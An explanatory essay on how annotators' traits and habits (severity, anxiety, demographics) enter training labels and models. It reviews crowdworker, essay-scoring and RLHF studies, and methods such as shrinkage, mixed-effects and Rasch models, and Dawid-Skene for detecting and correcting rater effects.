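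They could have tested it with a study of about the same size. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* requires roughly (2.8 / *r*)² people. If anxiety correlates .14 with severity, and severity accounts for 10% of the variance, five tweets per person measure severity well enough to yield an observed correlation of about .11. Detecting that would take about 630 raters, and Gruda and Hasan had 604. But the raters would also have had to fill in the anxiety questionnaire about themselves.

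## Whether models learn the rater, and how to test for it

Even if anxious raters score tweets higher than calm raters do, the difference matters only if a model learns it. Random assignment should keep a model from learning individual raters' tendencies, but it should still learn a tendency that the whole pool shares. Some of the best-known tests of what a model has learned can detect only differences between individual raters.

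### Tests on text that workers wrote

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran four tests on datasets of text written by crowdworkers. For OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 science questions, and for CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote 402,517 sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. A few people wrote most of the examples in all three datasets, especially the two sets of questions.

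Geva and colleagues first trained BERT on examples with and without a code identifying the worker. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Without the worker's code | With the code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2 | 56.4 | .018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6 | 55.3 | .12 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 84.5 | < .001 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The other two gains show that workers differed in ways that help predict the right answer, but they don't show that a model without the codes learns those differences.

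"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" tested whether BERT could recognise a worker from the text alone. BERT labelled each example as the work of one of the dataset's five most productive workers or of "other". F1 scores for individual workers ranged from .76 to .91 on CommonsenseQA but stayed below .5 on MNLI. For the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, the score was .8. A model trained on CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA could therefore tell some workers apart.

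The third test was a rater-disjoint split, in which no rater (here, no writer) contributes to both the training set and the test set. Geva and colleagues held out all the examples written by five less productive workers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five different groups of workers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower for the held-out workers. These test sets contained only about 45 to 130 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell in all five comparisons. Results for the other datasets were mixed, ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 on CommonsenseQA, and from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 on MNLI.

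A drop in accuracy might only mean that the held-out people wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just harder, adding a few examples should have made little difference. Instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top workers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, so the differences between workers there seem to reflect difficulty.

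Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, also measured a psychological characteristic of the workers. They asked 73 people to write 1,225 reading-comprehension questions and recorded signs of low effort, such as short working times and copying from the passage. Forty-nine of them also took versions of the cognitive reflection test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Their scores correlated moderately with the signs of low effort, and models trained on questions written by the workers who took the most shortcuts generalised worse. But this links the test scores to the models only indirectly, through working habits, and taking shortcuts is not a personality trait like anxiety.

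### What changes when people only rate

Gruda and Hasan's raters did not write the tweets, so the text contained the style of its author but no trace of the rater. Under random assignment,

probability that rater *j* rated a tweet, given its text = probability that rater *j* rated any tweet

and a model can't recognise raters better than by guessing the most active ones. The recognition test is still useful as a check on the assignment. If a model can predict from an item who rated it, the project has linked raters to content, perhaps through batches or specialist teams.

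Models may also learn the style of the people who wrote the items, which is a separate problem from learning the rater. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It reports an F1 of 89.3% for detecting anxiety in posts by new authors, and about 0.7 points more when the same authors could appear in both the training and test data.

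Adding a code for the rater helps a model predict ratings, as Deng and colleagues showed with rater vectors, because severity and interaction affect the label even when the text contains no sign of them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) describes the simplest version, which gives a language model the rater's code followed by the text, and warns that it may miss finer differences between raters. If the code improves predictions, the labels contain rater effects, but they may contain such effects even if predictions don't improve. An improvement also doesn't show that a model trained on averages, like Gruda and Hasan's, has learned anything about the raters.

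If a model predicts each rater's labels separately, researchers can also check whether the predicted labels agree and disagree across raters in the same pattern as the real ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, describes measures for this. These measures don't apply to a model that gives one score per tweet.

### Essay-scoring engines

The most direct evidence about ratings comes from schools and examination boards, which have long graded essays with programs trained on human scores. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing assessment to examine how severity and centrality (a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale) in the training ratings affect such programs. They concluded that the programs' scores "may replicate these effects".

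This is consistent with the argument for random assignment, which concerns only differences between raters. If all the raters who scored the training essays are severe, the engine's scores will be too low.

Centrality is harder to trace to the raters, because a model's imperfect predictions also stay near the middle of the scale. In an ordinary least-squares regression, measured on its training data,

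standard deviation of predictions = √R² × standard deviation of labels

With an R² of .49, as in Gruda and Hasan's test, a model's predictions would have only about 70% of the labels' spread, even if no rater avoided the ends of the scale. Researchers therefore need to compare models trained on ratings with different amounts of centrality, not just compare one model's predictions with its raters' labels.

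Iverson (2017), in *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, simulated how rater bias enters the samples from which engines learn. The amount of bias did not directly affect how well a sample recovered the essay writers' true ability. But the choice between two statistical models of bias changed the results, because the models added very different amounts of error. Sampling designs with equal allocation, which draw the same number of cases from each group, recovered ability better than simple random sampling. The simulation suggests that the form of a bias and the choice of essays can matter as much as the size of the bias, though it tested samples of scores, not engines trained on them. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso, in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, study the same question using real essays with raters' comments and scores.

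Agreement with human raters, the usual test of a scoring engine, reveals little about rater effects, because an engine that copied its raters' severity perfectly would agree with them more. The Center for Assessment warns in *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of raters' inaccuracy. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) trained an engine on 87 essay questions. Two human raters gave the same score 43% to 87% of the time, depending on the question, and the engine agreed with the humans more often on questions where the humans agreed with each other (r = .73). Noisy labels probably explain part of this, but some questions may simply be easier for both people and programs to score.

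A more informative test is to change how much each rater contributes to a label. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested engines for French language exams on two sets of essays. In the main set, each rater typically determined half of the score, but in the second set no rater counted for more than about 10%. The engines' performance was stable across the two sets. If they had mainly learned the habits of individual raters, they should have done worse on the second set, where those habits largely average out. However, this comparison can't detect a severity common to all French examiners, because it would be present in both sets.

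### The model as one more rater

Examination boards measure severity with many-facet Rasch models. For an answer that earns either full credit or none, the basic version is

log-odds of full credit = ability − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater

The program estimates all three from a large set of overlapping scores. Severity can be stable. Eckes cites research on language tests in which raters still differed in severity after training, and other research in which the differences lasted for three years.

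Researchers can include a trained model in this kind of analysis as another rater. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) did so, using a closely related statistical model, for a large language model and a program trained to score teachers' answers. On both tasks, the trained program was stricter than all the human raters, and the language model was more lenient than all of them.

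A program that had learned only the average severity of these raters would have been between them in severity. This one was not, possibly because a classifier usually picks the most probable label. If 40% of a certain kind of answer earns full credit, a classifier that can't distinguish those answers from the rest will give full credit to none of that kind. A model can therefore be severe even if its raters are not, so its severity alone doesn't show what it learned from them.

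Models can score everything several times, which separates the interaction between judge and essay from momentary error in a way that human ratings rarely allow. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every model judge score every essay repeatedly, producing more than 100,000 scorings. The study also looked for updates that change a judge's severity without changing its agreement with humans. In four of five comparisons between versions, agreement changed along with severity, so agreement statistics would have given some warning.

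The basic Rasch model also assumes that a rater is equally severe with everyone. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* paper criticises this assumption and the assumption that severity doesn't depend on the order in which a rater works. If anxiety affects only ambiguous tweets, a Rasch analysis would show a small average severity and miss the larger effect on those tweets unless it included an interaction.

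### Testing a model on new raters

Geva and colleagues recommend rater-disjoint splits, in which no rater appears in both the training and test sets, for text that workers write. Several newer projects use these splits for ratings. *Beyond Demographics* and *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) both do so, but allow the same texts in both sets. A model can then do well on new raters partly by reproducing what other people said about the same text. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports results for known and new raters separately, and also measures how closely the spread of predicted ratings matches the real spread. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, by contrast, every rater has at least one label in the training set, so the test measures how well models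 predict raters whose labels were also used in training.

The best-known test of this type is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the preference labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. They held out each group in turn and repeated the training with three random starting points. The reward models predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the held-out raters' preferences, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for raters in the training set.

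Guessing would be right half the time, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing. New raters also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The small gap supports Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that their models had not simply overfitted to the people who trained them.

But the test says nothing about tendencies that old and new raters share. Suppose that everyone in a pool leans by *b* points on a certain subject, and that the training and test raters deviate from this by *c*₁ and *c*₂ on average. For a model that has learned its labels perfectly,

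new raters' labels − model's predictions = (*b* + *c*₂) − (*b* + *c*₁) = *c*₂ − *c*₁

The test cannot detect a leaning that the original and new raters share. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that raters therefore favoured answers that hedge and that the reward model learned this preference. New raters with the same instructions would probably favour hedging too, so the test would count the learned preference as accuracy.

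In a large, randomly assigned pool, even *c*₂ − *c*₁ is tiny. If individual leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and Gruda and Hasan had split their 604 raters in half, the two halves' average leanings would typically differ by only about 0.02 points. A rater-disjoint split of their data would therefore almost certainly have shown no drop, whether or not the raters' anxiety had shifted the scores.

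### Comparing predictions with different groups' labels

Researchers can test for a shared tendency by using people who differ from the original raters. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022), Ding, You and colleagues took 500 short video clips from MOSEI, a well-known dataset of speakers giving opinions. They had 886 people in the United States rate how positive or negative the speakers were. Each person rated 30 items, and about 15 people rated each item. The researchers also knew the raters' age, gender and ethnicity.

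Ding and colleagues divided the raters into 16 groups by age and gender, then weighted the groups differently to create labels for hypothetical rater pools. One pool matched the US population. They used a computer search to find the pools whose labels were most and least similar to the original ones. They then compared the new labels with the original human labels and with the predictions of three models trained on those original labels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of telling positive from negative.

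| | Original labels | US mix | Most similar mix | Least similar mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 79.1 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 72.9 |
| MAG-BERT | 81.1 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| MAG-XLNet | 86.1 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Original human labels | 100 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 78.5 |

Between the most and least similar mixes, the models lost 3.7 to 4.9 points and the original human labels lost 3.3. Ding and colleagues take the models' larger losses as a sign of overfitting to properties of the original labels that vary with demographics. But the difference is small. For MulT, the extra 1.6 points correspond to about eight of the 500 clips. The search could also put most of the weight on a few small groups, which leaves some labels dependent on one or two people. Such labels are noisy, which lowers any model's accuracy.

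The results for MAG-XLNet are stronger evidence that a model can learn something specific to its labels. It was 7 points more accurate than MulT on the original labels, but 1.6 points less accurate on labels weighted to match the US population. Most of this change probably has little to do with demographics, because MAG-XLNet lost 9.5 points even with the demographic mix most similar to the original raters'. The new raters also had different instructions, because Ding and colleagues did not have the training videos shown to the original raters.

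This kind of test shows whose judgments a model matches best, which is useful to anyone who wants to apply the model to a particular group. But all three models learned from the same original labels, so researchers would have to train separate models on different raters' labels to find out whether the choice of raters changes the model.

### Training a model for each group

In a small psychiatric pilot study, *Predicting Affect Classification in Mental Status Examination*, Barzilay, Israel and colleagues (2019) trained a separate model for each rater. Five senior psychiatrists watched interviews with the same 25 patients with schizophrenia and classified the emotion each patient showed. One psychiatrist described every patient's mood as normal, while another rated the mood of 54% of them as low. On average, two psychiatrists agreed about a patient's mood 54% of the time.

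The programs learned only from measurements of the patients' faces. For the psychiatrist who saw low mood most often, the program correctly predicted 79% of the judgments on patients it had not seen, compared with 54% for always guessing "low". For another psychiatrist, the figures were 75% and 71%, a difference of one patient. A model of the psychiatrist who saw only normal moods would always answer "normal". With one rater, everything systematic about that person's judgment goes into the labels, and there are no other raters to average it out. Testing each program against the other psychiatrists' labels would have shown how much of what it learned was specific to one psychiatrist.

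Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, came closer to the test that the tweet study needed. They used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, and chose comments with at least six raters from each of two groups, such as men and women. For the same comments, they made one set of labels from each group and a mixed set with three raters from each. They trained 20 classifiers on each set, using a new random selection of raters each time. The table gives the average F1 scores.

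| Raters of the training comments | Tested on own group's labels | Tested on the other group's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | .850 | .855 | .829 |
| Women | .859 | .846 | .838 |
| Native English speakers | .814 | .818 | .816 |
| Non-native speakers | .786 | .768 | .764 |
| Under 30 | .853 | .833 | .863 |
| Over 30 | .870 | .858 | .883 |
| High school or less | .885 | .861 | .873 |
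| More than high school | .830 | .839 | .839 |

On the mixed labels, the classifiers differed significantly depending on the raters' first language, age and education, but not their gender. Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that the groups bring different norms to the task. An earlier study by Binns and colleagues did find a difference between men and women in judgments of offensive content, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that the effect of gender depends on the task.

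Differing norms do not explain the scores very well. If each classifier had learned its own group's view of what counts as an attack, it should predict that group's labels better than the other group's classifier does. Yet classifiers trained on native speakers' labels were better at predicting non-native speakers' labels (.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels were (.786). The same is true of the labels from under-30s and from people with more than a high-school education. Each group's classifiers did best on its own labels only for gender, and then by just .004. Some groups' labels may instead be easier to learn from.

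The significance tests also have a weakness, because the 20 classifiers in each set are not independent samples of, say, older people. The classifiers learned from the same comments and often from some of the same raters. Repeating the procedure with raters divided at random would show how much two sets of classifiers differ when the groups are not defined by a trait such as age.

### The test the tweet study lacked

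Gruda and Hasan could have tested whether their raters' anxiety affected the model by measuring it and then training separate models on the same tweets:

1. Measure each rater's trait anxiety and Big Five traits a few days before the ratings, so that the questions don't influence the ratings, and measure state anxiety on the day.
2. Assign tweets at random, but give each tweet equal numbers of raters from the more anxious half and the calmer half.
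3. Estimate each rater's severity by comparing their scores with other people's scores for the same tweets, and correlate it with the rater's traits.
4. Train one model on the anxious half's labels and another on the calm half's labels, using the same tweets and settings.
5. Have both models score several thousand new tweets, and compare the two scores for each tweet.
6. Repeat the training and comparison many times with random halves. If the anxious and calm models differ more than 95% of the random pairs do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

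The correlation shows whether anxious people rate differently, and the separate models show whether that difference carries over to the scores of tweets that nobody rated. Measuring the traits is practical. *P1SCO* recorded its raters' Big Five traits, and *Persona-E²* gave its raters a 120-question personality test. A longer test takes more time but measures each trait more precisely.

The number of raters matters more than the number of ratings. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, tested whether raters were better at judging people similar to themselves. With two raters and 14 data points, it found a correlation of .78 for matching gender, but the effect collapsed when a third rater was added.

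As estimated earlier, a study with about 600 raters has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11 between anxiety and estimated severity. The table converts this correlation into points on the anxiety scale and extends the estimate to larger pools, with the same assumptions about severity and the number of tweets per person. The median split puts the two halves about 1.6 standard deviations apart in anxiety.

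| Raters | Smallest shift per standard deviation of anxiety that the correlation would detect | Smallest shift that the two models' average scores would detect |
|---|---|---|
| 604 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 1,200 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 2,400 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

The evidence on personality suggests a plausible shift of 0.02 to 0.11 points, so a study with 604 raters would detect most of that range, but not all of it. The correlation is more sensitive than the comparison between models because it uses each person's exact anxiety score. Researchers could improve the comparison between models by screening about 900 people and inviting only the most and least anxious thirds. These groups would differ in anxiety by about 2.2 standard deviations, and a study with 604 raters could then detect a shift of 0.033 points.

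The researchers should also compare the models separately on ambiguous and clear tweets, because only a shift that depends on a tweet's content changes how users rank. They should have other people mark the ambiguous tweets before the comparison.

Unlike a rater-disjoint split, this test can reveal a shift that affects the whole pool, because even an anxious pool contains calmer and more anxious people. If the two models differ by 0.16 points on average, which is 0.10 points per standard deviation of anxiety, then a pool half a standard deviation more anxious than the population gives scores about 0.05 points too high. This assumes that the effect grows linearly with anxiety, and that the difference is due to anxiety rather than something associated with it, such as age. Recording raters' age and Big Five traits helps check the second assumption.

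Comparing the two models' predictions also avoids having to judge which model is more accurate, which can depend on the choice of reference. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) tested how raters' traits related to their accuracy in labelling medical images. Raters higher in neuroticism had slightly lower odds of matching the original labels (odds ratio 0.94) but higher odds of matching an independent radiologist's reference (1.18). Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers declined to draw any conclusion about personality.

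The test would still miss errors unrelated to the measured traits. If calm and anxious raters both take a sarcastic tweet literally, both models will learn the same mistake. The best source for finding such mistakes is the person who wrote the tweet, who knows what it meant. Researchers could ask some tweeters to answer the six anxiety questions about themselves soon after tweeting, then compare their answers with both models' scores.

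## Whether rater effects can be removed without losing the signal

Researchers can try to remove rater effects from a dataset's labels before training a model on them, using methods that range from simple subtraction to neural networks. Every method has to separate differences between raters from differences between the items they happened to see, because either can make one rater's scores higher than another's. A correction that confuses the two removes real differences between items along with the rater effect.

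### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction shifts each rater's scores until every rater has the same average:

corrected score = rating − (rater's average − overall average)

Shifting each rater's scores so that their average matches the overall average works if all raters saw tweets that were equally anxious on average. Suppose, however, that Rater C's tweets happened to be more anxious than Rater D's. C's scores average 2.8, D's average 2.2, and the overall average is 2.5, so the correction lowers all of C's scores by 0.3 and raises all of D's by 0.3. But a typical rater would have given C's tweets an average of 2.7 and D's an average of 2.3, so C's scores were only 0.1 too high and D's only 0.1 too low. The other 0.2 of each correction removes real differences between the tweets. This leaves C's scores 0.2 too low and D's 0.2 too high, which is twice the original error.

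Random assignment prevents systematic differences of this kind, but chance differences remain. If the tweets' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of five random tweets typically differs from the overall average by 0.7 / √5 = 0.31 points. Severity, with the standard deviation of 0.4 assumed earlier, is not much larger. A rater with a high average may see too much anxiety or may have received anxious tweets, so the researcher should remove only part of the deviation:

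share to remove = severity variance / (severity variance + item variance / *n*)

*n* is the number of ratings the rater gave. With five ratings, the share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.098), or 62%. Statisticians call this partial correction shrinkage. The table shows the typical difference, in points, between a rater's severity and the amount subtracted.

| Ratings per rater | Share to remove | Error with no correction | Error with full subtraction | Error with shrinkage |
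|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 87% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With one rating per person, full subtraction would give every tweet the same score and destroy the data. With a hundred, shrinkage hardly matters.

These figures ignore interaction and momentary error. If the two together have a standard deviation of 0.25, the share for five ratings falls from 62% to 59%. Comparing each rater's scores with those of four other raters per tweet raises the share to 87%, because the tweets' values cancel. This comparison would also have helped with Raters C and D, since other people would have given C's tweets high scores too.

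For labels like Gruda and Hasan's, the benefit would still be small. Averaging five ratings already reduces severity noise to 0.18 points, and the correction would reduce it to about 0.08. The labels' reliability would rise from about .92 to .96, but the model trained on them explained only about half of the variance. Projects with one rating per item and many ratings per person, such as Akrami and colleagues' corpus of Swedish texts, have more to gain.

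Subtracting a constant also can't remove an interaction. Suppose an anxious rater adds 0.4 points to ambiguous tweets and nothing to clear ones, and half of the tweets are ambiguous. The rater's severity is then 0.2. Subtracting it leaves the ambiguous tweets 0.2 points too high and the clear ones 0.2 points too low, so the false difference of 0.4 between them remains.

### Mixed-effects models

Comparing a rater with others works less well when the others are unusually severe or have rated very few items. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating all items and raters together. It uses the earlier sum for a rating, with interaction and momentary error combined into one error term, and treats item values and severities as random draws from two bell curves. A program estimates the width of each curve, then finds the most probable value for every item and rater. The model applies shrinkage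 automatically, so a rater with five ratings gets a smaller correction than one with 500 ratings and the same average deviation. The estimated item values become the training labels.

Separating rater effects from the signal requires assuming that each rater's severity is constant and unrelated to the items' values, and that errors are independent. If a project sends its most worrying messages to its strictest raters, the program may attribute some of the difference between messages to the raters, or the reverse. Researchers can estimate each rater's severity freely instead of assuming that severities follow a bell curve. The result then depends less on severity being unrelated to the items' values, but it is noisier when raters have few ratings.

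Researchers can add an interaction by giving each rater a separate shift for each subject. But a person who has rated five tweets may have seen only one about a boss, and one rating is weak evidence of how that person reacts to bosses in general.

If the project has measured the raters' traits, it can also split severity into two parts:

severity = γ × rater's trait anxiety + remainder

Trait anxiety is measured in standard deviations, so γ is the shift for each standard deviation of anxiety. The first two views disagree about this shift. A second coefficient for ambiguous tweets would show whether anxious raters react more strongly to them. Because γ is estimated from all the raters together, it can be fairly precise even when no single rater's severity is.

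### Many-facet Rasch models

Subtracting a rater's bias can push scores off the scale. If a rater overestimates anxiety by 0.3 points, correcting a rating of 1, the lowest possible answer, gives 0.7. The many-facet Rasch models that examination boards use avoid this because they treat a rater's severity as a change in the odds of choosing an answer.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used such a model to place 50,070 social media comments on a scale from supportive to genocidal. For each comment, raters answered ten questions on matters such as insult, respect and violence. The model assumes that

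log(probability of answer *k* / probability of answer *k* − 1) = comment's hatefulness − difficulty of the question − severity − threshold for answer *k*

Severity has the opposite sign here from the earlier sums because a severe rater is less likely to choose a high answer. It matters most for borderline comments. Suppose a comment's hatefulness exceeds the sum of the question's difficulty and the threshold by 1. Between two neighbouring answers, a rater with a severity of −0.5 chooses the higher one 82% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. If the comment's hatefulness exceeds the sum by 5, both raters choose the higher answer at least 98% of the time.

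Besides constant severity, the model's basic form assumes that all raters are equally consistent. The ratings must also link the raters through shared comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each of their 11,143 raters six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others that overlapped with other raters' comments. Each person's comments also covered the full predicted range from supportive to hateful. The severity estimates had a reliability of .94, so they needed little shrinkage. This was possible because each person gave about 260 answers, compared with about 30 from each of Gruda and Hasan's raters.

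Kennedy and colleagues then trained the language model RoBERTa to predict the answers to the ten questions. They also gave it the rater's severity as an input, so that it could attribute part of an answer to the rater instead of to the words. Scores calculated from its predictions correlated at .843 with the corrected hate scores, compared with .839 for a model that predicted the corrected scores directly. Neither number measures the benefit of the correction, because the comparison did not include a model trained on plain averages.

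### Cleaning essay scores before training

Raters also differ in how consistently they score and in how willing they are to use the ends of the scale. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, describe an extended model that includes both:

log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = 1.7 × consistency × (essay quality − severity − rater's threshold for *k*)

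A statistical model of scoring can account for how closely each rater's scores follow the quality of the essays. It can also give each rater separate thresholds, which can describe someone who rarely gives the lowest or highest score. Uto and Aramaki fitted this extended model and two simpler Rasch models to scores that 38 crowdworkers had given to 1,805 school essays. On a check where a good fit gives a value near .5, the extended model had .56, while both simpler ones had 1.00. Correcting for severity alone would therefore have missed real differences between these raters.

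Okano and Uto (2020), in *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法*, whose Japanese title means "An automated essay scoring method robust to annotator bias", tested whether cleaning the scores makes a trained model less dependent on who rated what. They used almost the same essay data and took these steps:

1. They estimated each rater's characteristics from all the ratings.
2. For each essay, they randomly picked the score of one of its three to five raters. They did this ten times to create ten datasets.
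3. They corrected the scores in each dataset for the raters' characteristics.
4. They trained a neural network on each dataset, once with raw scores and once with corrected ones, and compared the predictions across datasets.

The table shows how much the ten versions differed from one another. The typical difference is in points on a five-point scale, and weighted kappa measures agreement, with 1 being perfect.

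| | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference between labels | 0.914 | 0.526 |
| Weighted kappa of labels | .409 | .454 |
| Typical difference between predictions | 0.260 | 0.160 |
| Weighted kappa of predictions | .678 | .785 |

Correcting the scores made the predictions more stable. But even without correction, the networks' predictions differed far less than the labels they were trained on. This is expected under the first view, because the rater whose score each essay received was chosen at random.

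However, a program can be stable without being accurate, for example by giving every essay a 3. Models of this kind also pull uncertain scores towards the middle, which makes labels more similar even if they are no more accurate. This may explain why the difference between labels fell by over 40% while their kappa rose only slightly. The corrected version also had an advantage, because the raters' characteristics were estimated from all the ratings, including those left out of each dataset.

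Accuracy is harder to measure because test labels contain rater effects too. If a project corrects only its training labels, the model can seem less accurate on the test labels even when its predictions have improved. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) addresses a related problem, using classical test theory to calculate the highest agreement an essay scorer could achieve.

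### Raters who share no items

Universities and testing companies often have separate teams score separate groups of essays. Uto and Aramaki imitated this by dividing their data into two groups with no essays or raters in common. In one condition, the second group's essays were weaker, with an average quality of −0.71 compared with 0.03 in the first, where the standard deviation of quality was about 0.9. But when they fitted the model to the second group alone, the essays' average quality came out as 0.01. The raters' average severity came out as −0.26 instead of −1.01, so the model had attributed the essays' weakness to rater severity.

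This is the same problem as with Raters C and D, but on a larger scale, and a more sophisticated model did not solve it. The two groups need something in common. The table shows the typical error in the estimated quality of the second group's essays, averaged over eight conditions.

| Link between the groups | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Five writers whose essays both groups of raters scored | 0.47 |
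| Ten such writers | 0.37 |
| An automated scorer | 0.34 |

Uto and Aramaki proposed the automated scorer. They trained it on the first group's corrected scores, had it score the second group's essays, and used the average and spread of its scores to put both groups on one scale. This worked about as well as using ten shared writers and required no extra ratings. However, the scorer would also carry over any tendency that the first group's raters shared.

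### Estimating errors in categories

Nobody can subtract severity from a label such as "anxious" or "calm". Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for categories in patient records. It assumes that each item has one true category and that each rater makes errors at fixed rates. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label to items in each true category. If raters err independently of one another,

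probability of category *c* ∝ share of items in *c* × product of the raters' probabilities of giving their labels to an item in *c*

The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Researchers know neither the true categories nor the confusion matrices at the start, so the algorithm uses its estimate of each to improve its estimate of the other. Suppose three people label ten invented tweets.

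| Tweets | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | anxious | anxious | anxious | anxious |
| 4 | anxious | anxious | calm | anxious |
| 5–7 | anxious | calm | calm | calm |
| 8–10 | calm | anxious | calm | calm |

One round has three steps:

1. Start with the majority labels. Four of the ten tweets are anxious and six are calm, so the shares are 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Estimate each rater's errors. Raters 1 and 2 called all four anxious tweets anxious, but also three of the six calm ones. Rater 3 called three of the four anxious tweets anxious and none of the calm ones.
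3. Use these rates to recalculate each tweet's category. For tweet 4, "anxious" gets 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.10, and "calm" gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. The probability that the tweet is anxious is therefore 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%.

The algorithm has overturned a two-to-one vote because Raters 1 and 2 often give the label "anxious" when others do not. In the next round, tweet 4 counts as 40% anxious and 60% calm, and its probability of being anxious falls to 17%. The other tweets keep their labels.

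Ten tweets are too few for such confidence. If Rater 3 missed the anxiety in tweet 4, the majority was right. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) adds a small fraction to each count so that no estimated rate is exactly 0 or 1.

A rater who answers "anxious" 90% of the time regardless of the tweet has no influence on the algorithm's result. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the algorithm can reverse the answers. But if too many raters are always wrong, it can no longer identify the true labels.

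The Dawid-Skene method can improve the models trained on its labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with majority voting on product names, using three, five or seven simulated votes per product. Classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher. A simpler method that gave reliable raters more weight was better than majority voting only with seven votes, and then by 0.6 points. Because it gives each rater a single weight, it can't distinguish someone who sees too much anxiety from someone who sees too little. Real people's errors may be less regular than simulated ones, so the gains could differ in practice.

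### Learning the raters and the classifier together

The Dawid-Skene method normally needs several labels per item because it ignores the text. Its neural successors train a classifier and the raters' confusion matrices at the same time:

probability that rater *j* gives label *k* = sum over categories *c* of (classifier's probability of *c* × rater *j*'s probability of giving *k* to an item in *c*)

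Suppose the classifier gives a tweet a 70% chance of being anxious. Rater 1 labels all anxious tweets and half of the calm ones as anxious, so the model predicts an 85% chance that Rater 1 will label this tweet anxious (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85). Training adjusts the classifier and the matrices until these predictions fit the raters' labels. Researchers then keep the classifier and discard the matrices, so the final model doesn't retain each rater's view, as the models designed to keep those views do.

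These methods can work with one label per text because similar texts labeled by different raters help estimate the matrices. Some newer methods also let a rater's errors depend on the text. This could capture an anxious rater's reaction to certain subjects, but it makes raters' errors harder to distinguish from real differences between the texts.

*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods, including majority voting and Dawid-Skene, on 35 datasets with labels from real people. It found that the methods' ranking depends on how researchers choose each method's settings. On a dataset of Reuters news texts, one method was best with its default settings but fifth after tuning, while another rose from ninth to first. Many earlier comparisons used default settings, and others tuned the methods on true labels, which a real project usually doesn't have, so a small advantage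 in an older comparison is weak evidence that one method is better. *crowd-hpo* also shows that researchers can find good settings using only the raters' own labels.

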